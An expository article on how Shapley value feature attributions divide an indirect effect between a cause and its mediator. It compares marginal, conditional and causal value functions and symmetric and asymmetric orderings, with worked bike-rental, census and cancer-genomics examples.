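# How Shapley values divide an indirect effect between a cause and its mediator

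## Shapley values when one feature causes another

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a number. An attribution method gives each feature a share of the difference between that number and the model's average prediction. The most prominent way to compute these shares is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first applied it to model predictions in 2010, according to Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) in their paper on the software package *shapr*. This use became popular after Lundberg and Lee published their SHAP method in 2017.

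Shapley values are harder to interpret when features are related, as they often are. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from seven features, including the time of year and the temperature. Season influences temperature, which influences the predicted number of rentals. Season is therefore a *cause*, a feature that influences another feature in the world, and temperature is a *mediator*, a feature through which a cause acts on the prediction. Suppose the model predicts few rentals for a freezing day in January. Part of the shortfall arises because January is cold, and someone has to decide whether to attribute that part to season or to temperature.

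### Contributions averaged over orderings

The calculation starts with none of the day's feature values known, so the best guess is the average prediction. The analyst then adds the features one at a time, and each feature's contribution is the change in the expected prediction when it is added. Since this contribution can depend on which features were added earlier, the Shapley value averages it over every possible *ordering* of the features.

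Two terms make this exact. A *coalition* S is the set of features already in place at a given step. A *value function* v gives the expected prediction, v(S), when only the features in S are in place. The contribution of feature i in an ordering π is

φᵢ(π) = v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i),

and with n features, which have n! orderings, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ φᵢ(π), summed over all orderings π.

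Many orderings put the same set of features ahead of i. Grouping them gives the form that most papers print, a sum over all coalitions S that do not contain i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of S precede i. With two features there are two orderings, so the formula becomes φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})].

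For a given value function, the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies these four axioms. *Efficiency* requires the attributions to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. *Linearity* means that if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, each feature's attribution is the same weighted sum of its attributions in those two. The *null player* axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. *Symmetry* gives equal attributions to two features that add the same amount to every coalition.

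Efficiency holds within each ordering, because the steps lead from the average prediction to the actual one and everything in between cancels. Any weighted average of orderings therefore satisfies it. Symmetry concerns the value function, not the model's formula. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) discusses the model f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2. The probability of a 2 is p for x₁ and q for x₂. For the input (2, 2), the attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q, so the feature with the rarer value gets more even though x₁ and x₂ play the same role in the formula.

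### What stands in for a missing feature

A model built for seven numbers cannot run on three. To compute v(S), the analyst keeps the known values x_S, fills in the remaining features X_R with draws from some distribution, and averages the model's output:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ].

The Shapley values now depend on the distribution of X_R. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in this kind of explanation. There are three main candidates for the distribution.

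*Marginal* Shapley values use P(X_R), the distribution of the missing features over the whole data set, whatever the coalition contains. This takes little computation, and almost all available software does it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional distribution, but Jullum and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee's estimation method computes the marginal version. The marginal version can create impossible inputs. In census data, for example, it can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband" (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019, *Asymmetric Shapley values*).

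*Conditional* Shapley values use P(X_R | X_S = x_S), the distribution of the missing features among cases that share the coalition's values. If the coalition includes the fact that a person has never married, the missing relationship value comes from those that never-married people report.

Heskes and colleagues proposed *causal* Shapley values, which use P(X_R | do(X_S = x_S)). The do-operator is Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, so do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x from outside rather than observing that X has that value. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, the intervention deletes every arrow into X and keeps the arrows out of X.

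Season and temperature show the difference. Someone who reads 13 degrees on a thermometer in Washington learns something about the date, since it is probably not July. If a gigantic heater brought the city's air to 13 degrees, the date would stay as it was, and the thermometer would no longer be a clue to it. The arrow from season to temperature is gone. An intervention on season (a purely hypothetical one) leaves that arrow in place, so setting the season to winter brings winter temperatures with it. Assuming that no hidden factor drives both features, setting the season and observing it have the same consequences for temperature. The conditional and the causal value function thus disagree in only one of the two cases:

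| Value function | Season in the coalition: the missing temperature comes from | Temperature in the coalition: the missing season comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | all days of the year | all days of the year |
| Conditional | days in that season | days with that temperature |
| Causal | days in that season | all days of the year |

To sample under an intervention, the analyst draws the missing features in order from causes to effects, each given the values of its causes. This requires knowledge that the data alone do not supply. Heskes and colleagues ask the analyst to specify at least a partial causal ordering of the features, and to judge whether correlated features within one group share a hidden cause or act on each other. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a 2022 review, recommends marginal and conditional values over causal ones largely because causal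 values are less practical.

Another example by Janzing and colleagues shows how much the choice of value function matters. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which doesn't use x₂, but in the data the two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average is ½, so there is ½ to divide between the features. The marginal value function gives x₂ nothing. The conditional one gives it ¼, because x₁ can be inferred from x₂. Under the causal value function, x₂ receives ¼ if it causes x₁, and nothing if x₁ causes it or if a third factor causes both.

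### The word "interventional"

"Interventional Shapley values" sounds like a name for the causal kind. In much of the literature it means the marginal kind.

This use of "interventional" rests on an argument by Janzing and colleagues, who distinguished the true features in the world from the model's inputs and applied the do-operator to the inputs. Changing the temperature input does not change the season input, however temperature and season are related in the world. On this reading, P(X_R | do(X_S = x_S)) equals P(X_R), and the interventional value function is the marginal one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) contrasts "interventional" with "conditional" in this sense, and Sarpong and Commey still use the label "Marginal (interventional)".

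Other authors use "interventional" differently. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) uses it for the version that follows causal relations between features in the world. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) defines it through the do-operator in general and treats the marginal kind as the special case that results from Janzing's separation of features and inputs. Heskes and colleagues chose the word "causal" to avoid this confusion, but that name is now ambiguous too. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026), "Causal SHAP" refers to the values of Heskes and colleagues, while *Causal SHAP* (2025) presents a separate method that weights features by causal effects estimated with the IDA algorithm. The formula for v(S) is therefore a more reliable way than the name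 to tell which version a paper uses.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Causal Shapley values can separate two parts of a feature's contribution at each step. Suppose the features in S are already set and feature i comes next. The *total effect* of i at this step is its whole contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It includes the effect of giving the model xᵢ instead of a random value, and the effect of any change that intervening on i causes in the distribution of the features not yet set.

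Heskes and colleagues separate the two with an intermediate quantity. Call it h: the expected prediction when the model receives xᵢ but the features still missing keep the distribution they had before, the one under do(X_S = x_S). Then

direct effect = h − v(S),

indirect effect = v(S ∪ {i}) − h,

and the two add up to the total effect. Averaging each part over the orderings splits the Shapley value itself into a direct and an indirect portion.

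Suppose season is the first feature to enter and its value is winter. Its direct effect is the change in the expected prediction when the model receives "winter" but the temperatures still come from the whole year. Its indirect effect is the further change when winter temperatures replace the year-round ones. If the model's formula does not use season, the direct effect is zero and any contribution from season is indirect. These are all effects on the model's prediction, so they would be the same even if the model were inaccurate and cold weather had no effect on real cyclists.

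The same decomposition works for conditional Shapley values if we observe features instead of intervening on them, although the "indirect effect" may then reflect only correlation. For marginal Shapley values, adding feature i doesn't change the distribution of the missing features, so h equals v(S ∪ {i}) and there is no indirect part.

An indirect effect also requires that the mediator has not yet been set. Once temperature is fixed at 13 degrees, setting the season cannot change it. Season therefore has an indirect effect through temperature only in the orderings where season comes before temperature.

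### A fixed sum and two choices

Heskes and colleagues compare October 10 and December 3, 2012. Both days had a temperature of about 13 degrees, which is low for October and high for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Jullum and colleagues used a baseline of about 4,537 for the same example. With that baseline, the attributions must add up to roughly 1,580 for the October day and 1,700 for the December day, whatever the method.

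Efficiency fixes the sum of the Shapley values, and that sum already includes the model's response to temperature. Season may well deserve credit for bringing about the usual temperature for the time of year, but any credit it receives for an effect that passes through temperature must come out of temperature's share. When season enters first, temperature gets credit only for the effect of departing from what is normal for that season. When temperature enters first, it gets credit for its entire effect, including the part that season brought about.

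So the division depends on which orderings go into the average. This choice is independent of the choice of value function, or "orthogonal" to it, as Heskes and colleagues put it. The general formula makes room for both:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) φᵢ(π), with weights w(π) that sum to 1.

The value function determines φᵢ(π), and the weights determine how much each ordering counts. Equal weights give the ordinary, symmetric Shapley value. Asymmetric Shapley values use unequal weights, usually by dropping every ordering in which an effect comes before its cause, and do not have to satisfy the symmetry axiom. The shapr package offers symmetric and asymmetric versions of conditional and causal values, but only the symmetric version of marginal values.

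The two best-known proposals differ in both their orderings and their value function. Frye and colleagues combined causes-first orderings with the conditional value function, whereas Heskes and colleagues combined all orderings with the causal value function. A difference between their results on the same prediction could therefore come from either choice. One has to keep the value function the same and change only the orderings to find out which.

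## The arithmetic of the split

A linear model with two features is enough to show how much the orderings alone can change the credit each feature receives. Heskes and colleagues work through this case in the supplement to their paper, once with equal weights on the two orderings and once with the cause always first. If we treat the weight as a variable, one formula covers both.

Let X₁ be the cause and X₂ the mediator, with an arrow from X₁ to X₂ and no hidden factor behind the two. Both features are centred, meaning that their values are deviations from their averages. The expected value of the mediator is proportional to the cause, and the model is a weighted sum:

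E[X₂ | x₁] = αx₁,

f(x₁, x₂) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂.

Here, α is the average change in the mediator per one-unit change in the cause, and β₁ and β₂ are the model's coefficients. Because the average prediction is 0, the two attributions must add up to f(x₁, x₂).

### One weight for two orderings

With two features there are four coalitions. Under the causal value function their values are

v(∅) = 0,

v({1}) = β₁x₁ + αβ₂x₁,

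v({2}) = β₂x₂,

v({1, 2}) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂.

Setting X₁ shifts the expected mediator from 0 to αx₁, which is where the second term of v({1}) comes from. Setting X₂ does nothing to X₁, whose average stays at 0, so v({2}) has only one term. Subtracting these values in the order in which the features enter gives each feature's contribution:

| Ordering | Cause | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Cause first | β₁x₁ + αβ₂x₁ | β₂x₂ − αβ₂x₁ |
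| Mediator first | β₁x₁ | β₂x₂ |

The two rows differ only in αβ₂x₁, the indirect effect. Entering the cause first adds this amount to the cause's share and subtracts it from the mediator's. The cause receives its direct effect, β₁x₁, in either order.

Now give the cause-first ordering a weight w between 0 and 1, and the other ordering the remaining 1 − w. The attributions become

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + wαβ₂x₁,

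φ₂ = β₂x₂ − wαβ₂x₁.

Setting w = 1 gives the whole indirect effect to the cause, w = ½ splits it equally, and w = 0 leaves it all with the mediator. Frye and colleagues call the weighting that puts causes first "distal" and the one that puts effects first "proximate". In this linear model, w = 0 also reproduces the marginal Shapley values.

Every weight satisfies efficiency, so there is no algebraic reason to prefer one. Any argument for a particular weight has to be based on what an explanation is supposed to do.

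### A mild day in midwinter

In an invented example, season is an index that runs from −1 in midwinter to +1 in midsummer, and α = 10, so midwinter days are on average 10 degrees colder than the average day of the year. The model predicts 80 more rentals per degree and does not use season directly (β₂ = 80, β₁ = 0). The day to explain is in midwinter (x₁ = −1), with a temperature 4 degrees below the yearly average (x₂ = −4). The model predicts 80 × (−4) = −320, or 320 rentals below average, and the indirect effect of season is 10 × 80 × (−1) = −800.

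| Weight on "cause first" | Season | Temperature | Temperature used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 (full reassignment) | −800 | +480 | −10 |
| w = ½ (equal split) | −400 | +80 | −5 |
| w = 0 (credit stays with the mediator) | 0 | −320 | 0 |

Temperature's attribution can be positive or negative for the same day and the same model because it depends on the comparison temperature, as the last column shows. The attribution is φ₂ = β₂(x₂ − wαx₁), or 80 rentals for every degree by which the day was warmer than the comparison temperature, wαx₁. The day was 4 degrees colder than the year's average (w = 0) but 6 degrees warmer than midwinter usually is (w = 1). The attribution changes sign at w = 0.4, where the comparison temperature equals the actual one.

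The values at w = 1 and at w = 0 all describe the model correctly. With w = 1, the −800 means an ordinary midwinter day would have 800 fewer predicted rentals than the average day, and the +480 is what the mild weather adds back. With w = 0, the −320 is the drop in predicted rentals from being 4 degrees below the yearly average, and season gets zero because the model does not use it once the temperature is set.

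The equal split is harder to put into words. Its +80 is the average of +480 and −320, and its comparison temperature of −5 is normal neither for midwinter nor for the year. On a day 6 degrees below average, which is still mild for midwinter, the equal split would give temperature −80. Someone who sees only "temperature: +80" can't tell from the sign whether the day was mild for the season or warm for the year. The mediator-first half of the average also sets a mediator to a value that it may have reached only because of its cause, while the cause is still unset. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*.

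A second invented day has the same temperature but falls early in autumn's cooling, with x₁ = −0.1. The normal temperature for that day is 1 degree below the yearly average. The prediction is again −320, but full reassignment now gives −80 to season and −240 to temperature, and the equal split gives −40 and −280. With w = 0 the explanation is the same as for the midwinter day, since the two days differ only in season. Heskes and colleagues likewise found that marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for their real October and December days.

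The mediator, temperature, loses wαβ₂x₁ because season, when it enters first, has already changed the expected temperature. This loss is not a negative indirect effect of temperature, since temperature's whole attribution is a direct effect.

### Credit that flows backwards

Replacing the causal value function with the conditional one changes only v({2}). There the cause's expected value is no longer 0. Suppose it is E[X₁ | x₂] = γx₂. Then v({2}) = β₂x₂ + γβ₁x₂, and the weighted attributions are

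φ₁ = β₁x₁ + wαβ₂x₁ − (1 − w)γβ₁x₂,

φ₂ = β₂x₂ − wαβ₂x₁ + (1 − w)γβ₁x₂.

With w = ½, these are the symmetric conditional values in the supplement by Heskes and colleagues. The new term moves part of the cause's *direct* effect to the mediator, against the direction of the arrow. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues call such effects "anticausal" in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025). In their example of a model that predicts salaries, education would get some of the credit that belongs to age, although giving someone a degree does not change their age.

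To see the size of the term, suppose the model also responds directly to season, with β₁ = 100, so that the prediction for the midwinter day is now −420. Let γ = 0.05, which together with α = 10 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between season and temperature. With equal weights, the causal value function gives season −500 and temperature +80, whereas the conditional one gives −490 and +70, moving ten rentals of season's direct effect to temperature. The transfer doubles at w = 0, where season receives −80 instead of −100 and temperature −340 instead of −320. "Leaving the credit with the mediator" is then misleading, since the mediator also receives credit for part of season's direct effect, which doesn't pass through it.

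The transfer disappears at every weight if β₁ = 0, as in the original example, because the conditional and causal value functions then agree. It also disappears if w = 1, because the cause then always enters first and v({2}) is never used. The asymmetric conditional values of Frye and colleagues therefore equal the asymmetric causal values in this chain, whatever the value of β₁. The whole difference between Frye's values and the symmetric causal values comes from the orderings, since Frye's method uses only the ordering in which the two value functions agree. On the real bike data, where the assumptions hold less exactly, Heskes and colleagues found the two asymmetric versions almost indistinguishable.

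### Longer chains

"Equal split" suggests that a cause keeps half of its indirect effect. It does with one mediator, but not with several in a row.

In a serial chain X₁ → X₂ → … → Xₖ, each feature depends only on the one before it and its own noise. If only Xₖ enters the model, then once X₅ is set, for example, also setting X₂ doesn't change the prediction, because X₂ affects the prediction only through X₅. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses the general version of this fact to speed up the computation. A coalition's causal value depends only on the members that can reach the output without passing through another member. In this chain, the only such member is the one furthest along.

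Let g(i) be the expected prediction after setting feature i, measured from the average prediction, with g(0) = 0. Then v(S) = g(i), where i is the last feature of the chain that belongs to S. Now write this value as a sum of steps:

dⱼ = g(j) − g(j − 1),

v(S) = d₁ + d₂ + … + dᵢ.

The step dⱼ is part of v(S) exactly when S contains at least one of the features from j to k. In any ordering, whichever of those features enters first brings in the whole of dⱼ, and the rest add nothing to it. There are k − j + 1 of them, and under equal weighting each is equally likely to come first. Each therefore receives dⱼ/(k − j + 1) on average. Adding up the steps in which feature i has a share gives

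φᵢ = d₁/k + d₂/(k − 1) + … + dᵢ/(k − i + 1).

The first cause shares only in the first step, so φ₁ = g(1)/k. Full reassignment uses the single ordering X₁, X₂, …, Xₖ and gives each feature the full value of its own step, φᵢ = dᵢ. The first cause then receives g(1), whatever the chain's length.

Game theorists call this calculation the *airport game*. Several aircraft share a runway, and the cost for any group of them is the cost of the runway that its largest member needs. Littlechild and Owen found the Shapley value of such games in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, and noticed that it matched a rule already proposed for airport landing charges. Under this rule, the aircraft that need a given stretch of runway divide its cost equally. Cabello and Chan (2018), in *Computing Shapley values in the plane*, state the rule step by step, with each aircraft paying what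 the next smaller one pays plus an equal share of the cost of the extra length. The last feature in the chain corresponds to the largest aircraft. The steps of a chain need not be positive, as runway lengths are, but the argument doesn't depend on their sign.

By contrast, when mediators don't influence each other and the model adds up their effects, the cause keeps half of the total indirect effect, however many mediators there are. Suppose that season acts on rentals through temperature and rainfall in this way. Season gets credit for each route in the orderings where it comes before that route's mediator, which is half of them. If the temperature and rainfall routes are worth −600 and −200, season receives −300 and −100.

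Both results follow from one rule for linear models. A first cause gets credit for a route only if it enters before every mediator on that route. With m mediators in a row, that happens in one ordering out of m + 1 on average, so the cause keeps 1/(m + 1) of what the route carries. A direct effect has no mediators and stays whole. (Interactions between features break the rule.)

### How many steps did someone record?

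The dependence on m would be harmless if the number of mediators were a fact about the world. Often it is a fact about the data set. Go back to the midwinter day and add a column for day length, which the date determines exactly. Assume for simplicity that season affects temperature only through day length. The model ignores the new column, so its predictions stay the same. Or leave day length out and add a column for the reading of a perfectly accurate thermometer, and let the model use that reading instead of the air temperature. Again no prediction changes. The equal weighting of orderings gives, in whole rentals:

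| Recorded chain | Attributions in the same order |
|---|---|
| Season → temperature | −400, +80 |
| Season → day length → temperature | −267, −267, +213 |
| Season → temperature → thermometer reading | −267, −27, −27 |

Season loses a third of its credit in both of the longer chains, although the extra column contains no new information. Adding the duplicates' credits together doesn't correct this. Season and day length together receive −533, where season alone had −400. Temperature and its thermometer reading together receive −53, where temperature alone had +80, so the duplicate column changes the sign of temperature's credit, as if the mild day had been cold.

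Full reassignment gives −800 to season and +480 to temperature in all three chains, and zero to the duplicate. Orderings that put effects first give −320 to the last feature in the chain and zero to everything before it. Neither split changes when someone inserts a step between season and temperature. But full reassignment does change when someone adds a feature before season. For example, a column for the Earth's position in its orbit would receive the entire −800, and season would receive zero.

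There is probably no definitive list of real intermediate steps that would settle the matter. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that a causal influence travels as a signal, which one can in principle inspect just after it leaves its source. It should therefore always be possible to insert another step that merely copies the cause. The paper proposes a different measure, which divides the uncertainty about an outcome among the variables according to the randomness each one adds. A pure copy adds no randomness, so it receives nothing and leaves the other contributions unchanged. Causal Shapley values do give credit to a copy, as the paper notes and the day-length example shows. But the proposed measure can also change when an intermediate variable with its own noise is removed, because it too averages over orderings.

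Under equal weighting, adding enough copies of season between season and temperature would bring season's own share arbitrarily close to zero. Season gets half only when the data set records exactly one mediator on the route.

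## The case for giving the cause the whole indirect effect

The case for full reassignment also starts from an exact copy. Suppose the season index and the length of the day determine each other exactly. Under the conditional value function, knowing one means knowing both, so the two features add the same amount to every coalition, and the symmetry axiom requires equal attributions. Frye and colleagues object that if one feature is the cause and the other follows from it with certainty, an analyst might want to give all the credit to the cause and none to the effect.

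They also show that the axiom applies mainly to redundant pairs of this kind. Two features add the same amount to every coalition only if they carry identical information about the model's output, whatever else one knows. If neither carries any, the null player axiom already gives both zero. More commonly, each feature determines the other. An equal division then makes the explanation longer than necessary, because two features share the credit for a single piece of information.

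Most mediators are not copies of their causes, though. Temperature varies within a season, so season and temperature do not add the same amount to every coalition, and the symmetry axiom does not apply to them directly. It still affects their shares, because the four axioms together lead to equal weights on all orderings. An analyst who gives up symmetry because of day length can therefore choose new weights for temperature too, but the day length example doesn't show which weights to choose. If the model's formula contains only day length, one could also argue that season should get none of the credit rather than all of it, and without symmetry either division is possible.

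### The three remaining axioms

Asymmetric Shapley values, whose weights lie between 0 and 1, satisfy the other three axioms. Efficiency holds for any weights that add up to 1. Linearity holds because every contribution is a difference between two values of v. The null player axiom holds because a feature that adds nothing to any coalition contributes zero in every ordering.

Frye and colleagues add that only these weighted averages satisfy the three axioms. This isn't quite right, because averages with negative weights can satisfy them too. If the cause-first ordering gets a weight of 1.5 for the mild midwinter day and the other ordering gets −0.5, season receives −1,200 and temperature +880. The sum is still −320 and the other two axioms still hold, but nobody would want this explanation. The game-theory paper *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* characterises the same family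 of averages by adding a monotonicity condition, which rules out negative weights.

Game theorists had studied these averages long before anyone used them to explain models. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, examined how each of Shapley's axioms narrows the possible ways of valuing a player. A survey by Monderer and Samet (2002), *Variations on the shapley value*, uses the name "quasivalues" for averages of a player's contributions that satisfy efficiency but not necessarily symmetry. Haimanko (2000) showed that quasivalues are the same thing as Weber's "random-order values". (Frye and colleagues attach each name to the other work.)

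The causes-first rule also has a precedent. In 1992, Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern introduced games under precedence constraints, in which some players can join only after certain others. *Power Measures and Solutions for Games under Precedence Constraints* (Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz, 2015) defines their value as the unweighted average of a player's contributions over all the orderings that respect the constraints. If an effect can join only after its causes, this is the causes-first formula. *A precedence constraint value revisited* (2016) adds that when the constraints only rank groups of players, the value equals one of the weighted Shapley values that Kalai and Samet proposed in the 1980s.

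In Faigle and Kern's games, a coalition that violates the constraints cannot form, so it has no value. An analyst who puts causes first, however, chooses not to use the expected prediction for a day with a known temperature and an unknown season, even though that prediction exists and is easy to interpret.

Faigle and Kern replaced symmetry with an axiom about groups that produce something only when every member is present. Each member's share is proportional to the number of permitted orderings in which that member is the last of the group to join. A mediator always joins after its cause, so it would receive everything that the two produce only in combination.

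### Causes first or effects first

Any set of weights gives an asymmetric Shapley value, but only some sets express causal knowledge. With more than two features, the distal weighting gives equal weight to every ordering that respects the known causal relations, and it favours explanations in terms of root causes. The proximate weighting favours immediate causes.

If an analyst knows nothing about the causal relations, no ordering violates either rule, and both weightings reduce to the ordinary Shapley value. An analyst who knows only that one feature is a cause of all the others can put it first and leave the rest in random order. An analyst who knows the complete causal chain uses a single ordering. The method can therefore work with very little causal knowledge, which matters for data sets with hundreds of features because analysts rarely know the full causal diagram.

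Frye and colleagues use a variant of the proximate weighting to look for discrimination in college admissions. They want to measure the influence of gender that remains after accounting for the choice of department.

### Sex and income in census data

Frye and colleagues tried the distal weighting on the public Census Income data set. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units to predict from twelve features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and its test accuracy was 84.7%. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which include marital status, education and working class, and left the order within each group open. This permits 4! × 8! = 967,680 orderings, or one in 495 of those possible.

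To compare features across the whole data set, they averaged each feature's contribution to the probability that the network gave to each person's true income class. These averages add up to the accuracy the network would have if it drew its answers at random from its predicted probabilities, minus the accuracy it would have without any features.

Sex had a fairly small value under equal weights but the largest value of all twelve features when the causes came first. Both calculations used the conditional value function, so the orderings alone account for the change. Sex helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and weekly working hours, and the distal weighting credits sex with the part of their contribution that could be predicted from sex. Frye and colleagues attribute roughly 3% of the accuracy to sex. This is substantial because 76% of the people belong to one income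 class, so guessing at random in the proportion 76 to 24 would already be right about 64% of the time.

The experiment shows that the choice of orderings can change which feature ranks highest. But there is no independent measure of how important sex is, and I would not assume that the whole 3% is causal.

 

Men and women marry in roughly equal numbers, so a strong association between sex and marital status in the data is probably partly due to which people the data set includes. The conditional value function treats such associations the same way as causal effects.

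Totals for groups of features are easier to check. If one group always enters first, its total is the accuracy the model gains from that group alone. A second experiment involved recognising epileptic seizures from one-second EEG recordings. The time-ordered asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 of 178 time steps, while the symmetric marginal values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. The running total of the asymmetric values closely followed the accuracy of separate classifiers that Frye and colleagues trained only on the time steps up to each point.

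### Genes and tumour stage

Medical researchers often judge the importance of genetic data by adding them to a model that already contains the usual clinical variables. The improvement is often disappointingly small. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison can understate the role of the genes, because the clinical variables include disease stage, through which genes may affect the outcome. Here the genes are the cause and disease stage is the mediator.

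In a linear model, causes-first orderings give the genes a familiar quantity. If x₁ is a single gene variable and x₂ the stage, the formula from the season example with w = 1 gives the genes

φ₁ = (β₁ + αβ₂)x₁.

Mediation analysis, the standard statistical method for separating direct from indirect effects, leads to the same expression. It estimates α by regressing the mediator on the cause, and β₁ and β₂ by regressing the outcome on both. The total effect per unit of x₁ is then β₁ + αβ₂. When the outcome is the model's prediction, the asymmetric value of the genes is this total effect multiplied by x₁.

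The equality becomes more complicated when other features are included. Van de Wiel and colleagues also include age, gender and the side of the tumour as confounders, which may be correlated with both genes and stage in directions that nobody has established. In their linear example with one correlated confounder, the genes' value also depends on the confounder's value, and the formula no longer has a simple interpretation.

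With one feature of each kind, genes (G), stage (D, for disease state) and a confounder (C), there are six orderings. Three of them put G before D, and each receives a weight of 1/3:

| Permitted ordering | Already in place when G enters | Already in place when D enters | Already in place when C enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, D, C | nothing | G | G and D |
| G, C, D | nothing | G and C | G |
| C, G, D | C | G and C | nothing |

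Stage's contribution to the coalition {G} therefore has a weight of 1/3, and its contribution to {G, C} has a weight of 2/3. Stage never enters an empty coalition or one that contains only C. For any feature h and permitted coalition S, the weight is

w_h(S) = (permitted orderings of S) × (permitted orderings of the features after h) / (permitted orderings of all features).

For stage and {G, C}, this gives 2 × 1 / 3. Van de Wiel and colleagues derived these coalition weights because there are usually far fewer coalitions than orderings. In the census experiment, for example, the 967,680 orderings pass through only 271 different coalitions.

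They applied the method to data from 845 patients with colorectal cancer. The data included 253 events, which in a study of relapse-free survival are normally relapses or deaths. The gene features were the expression levels of 500 genes, a standard molecular subtype, and a prediction of the tumour's stage from the gene expression. The researchers trained their models on 676 patients and tested them on the other 169. They measured performance by the C-index, the proportion of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. Guessing gives a C-index of 0.5.

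Their best model, a random forest called blockForest, had a C-index of 0.754. When they left out the genes and fitted the model again, it still reached 0.731, so the genes seemed to be worth only 0.023. The Shapley values divide the 0.254 above chance among all the features, and they give the genes much more:

| Model | Genes, equal weights | Genes, causes first | Stage, equal weights | Stage, causes first |
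|---|---|---|---|---|
| blockForest (random forest) | 0.130 | 0.173 | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| fusedTree (decision tree with regression on genes) | 0.122 | 0.170 | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| ridge0 (linear) | 0.075 | 0.143 | 0.118 | 0.058 |

Putting causes first raises the genes' share of blockForest's improvement over chance from about half to about two thirds. In fusedTree, genes and stage are practically equal until causes are put first. In the linear model, putting causes first reverses their ranking. A simulation produced a similar reversal. Under equal weights, a gene accounted for 25% of the variation in the outcome and stage for 50%, but with causes first, the gene accounted for 48% and stage for 26%.

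Most of the genes' gain in blockForest went to the two low-dimensional summaries, the molecular subtype and the predicted stage. The summaries' combined value rose from 0.053 to 0.091, while the value of the 500 expression levels rose only from 0.076 to 0.082. Van de Wiel and colleagues attribute this to the model's stronger restrictions on the expression levels.

Of the 0.043 that the genes gained in blockForest, 0.029 came from stage and 0.014 from the three confounders. The confounders' loss could be noise, since there were only 169 test patients, and in fusedTree stage lost slightly more than the genes gained. But the weights may also explain it. In the table of permitted orderings, G comes before C in two cases out of three. No rule orders G and C, but G has this advantage because it must come before D.

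The advantage would remain even if D contributed nothing. Suppose the model ignores D, and D contains no information beyond G. Deleting D would still reduce the proportion of orderings in which G precedes C from two thirds to one half, which could change the attributions of G and C. With nine such columns, the proportion would be ten elevenths. Extra columns can therefore change the result of full reassignment when some features have no fixed order. Algaba and colleagues show that Faigle and Kern's value has this weakness in general, and they propose an alternative that avoids it.

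Van de Wiel and colleagues also compared the genes' values between patients at different stages. The values differed much more clearly between stages when causes came first (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹) than with equal weights (p = 0.001), and the researchers conclude that the asymmetric version captures more of the mediation. This is weak support for the method, because the asymmetric version gives the genes credit for the stage they predict, and one would expect this credit to vary with the actual stage.

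They warn against interpreting the results causally without further assumptions. Causal Shapley values would require knowing how the confounders came to be correlated with genes and stage, which clinical researchers often don't know. The assumption that genes come before stage is easier to defend.

### What the mediator keeps

Like temperature on the midwinter day, the tumour's stage gets credit only for differing from the value its cause predicts. In the linear model, this credit is β₂(x₂ − αx₁). Frye and colleagues explain more generally that when one feature always comes after another, its value measures its effect when the earlier feature is already specified.

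Stage receives zero when the genes predict it exactly, and a negative value when they predict a later stage, even if the tumour is more advanced than average and the model adds risk for every stage. A small value for the mediator therefore doesn't mean that the model makes little use of it. If the genes determined the stage completely, stage would receive zero even in a model that used only stage. In the cancer data, the 0.062 for stage in blockForest is the average improvement in the C-index from learning a patient's stage when the gene features are already known. Stage remained a highly significant predictor even then, so it evidently contains information that the genes do not. A hospital that already records the stage and is considering buying gene tests needs to know what the genes add to the stage, and for that the 0.023 is a better guide than the 0.173.

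## The case for splitting the indirect effect equally

Frye and colleagues use causal knowledge to decide which orderings count, while Heskes and colleagues keep every ordering and use that knowledge to decide how the missing features respond at each step. Heskes and colleagues argue that an analyst who defines the value function by intervention instead of observation does not need to give up symmetry as well.

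With the conditional value function, there is a good reason to drop the orderings in which an effect enters before its cause, because those orderings give temperature credit that belongs to season. The causal value function prevents this without dropping any orderings, so dropping them would require a different reason.

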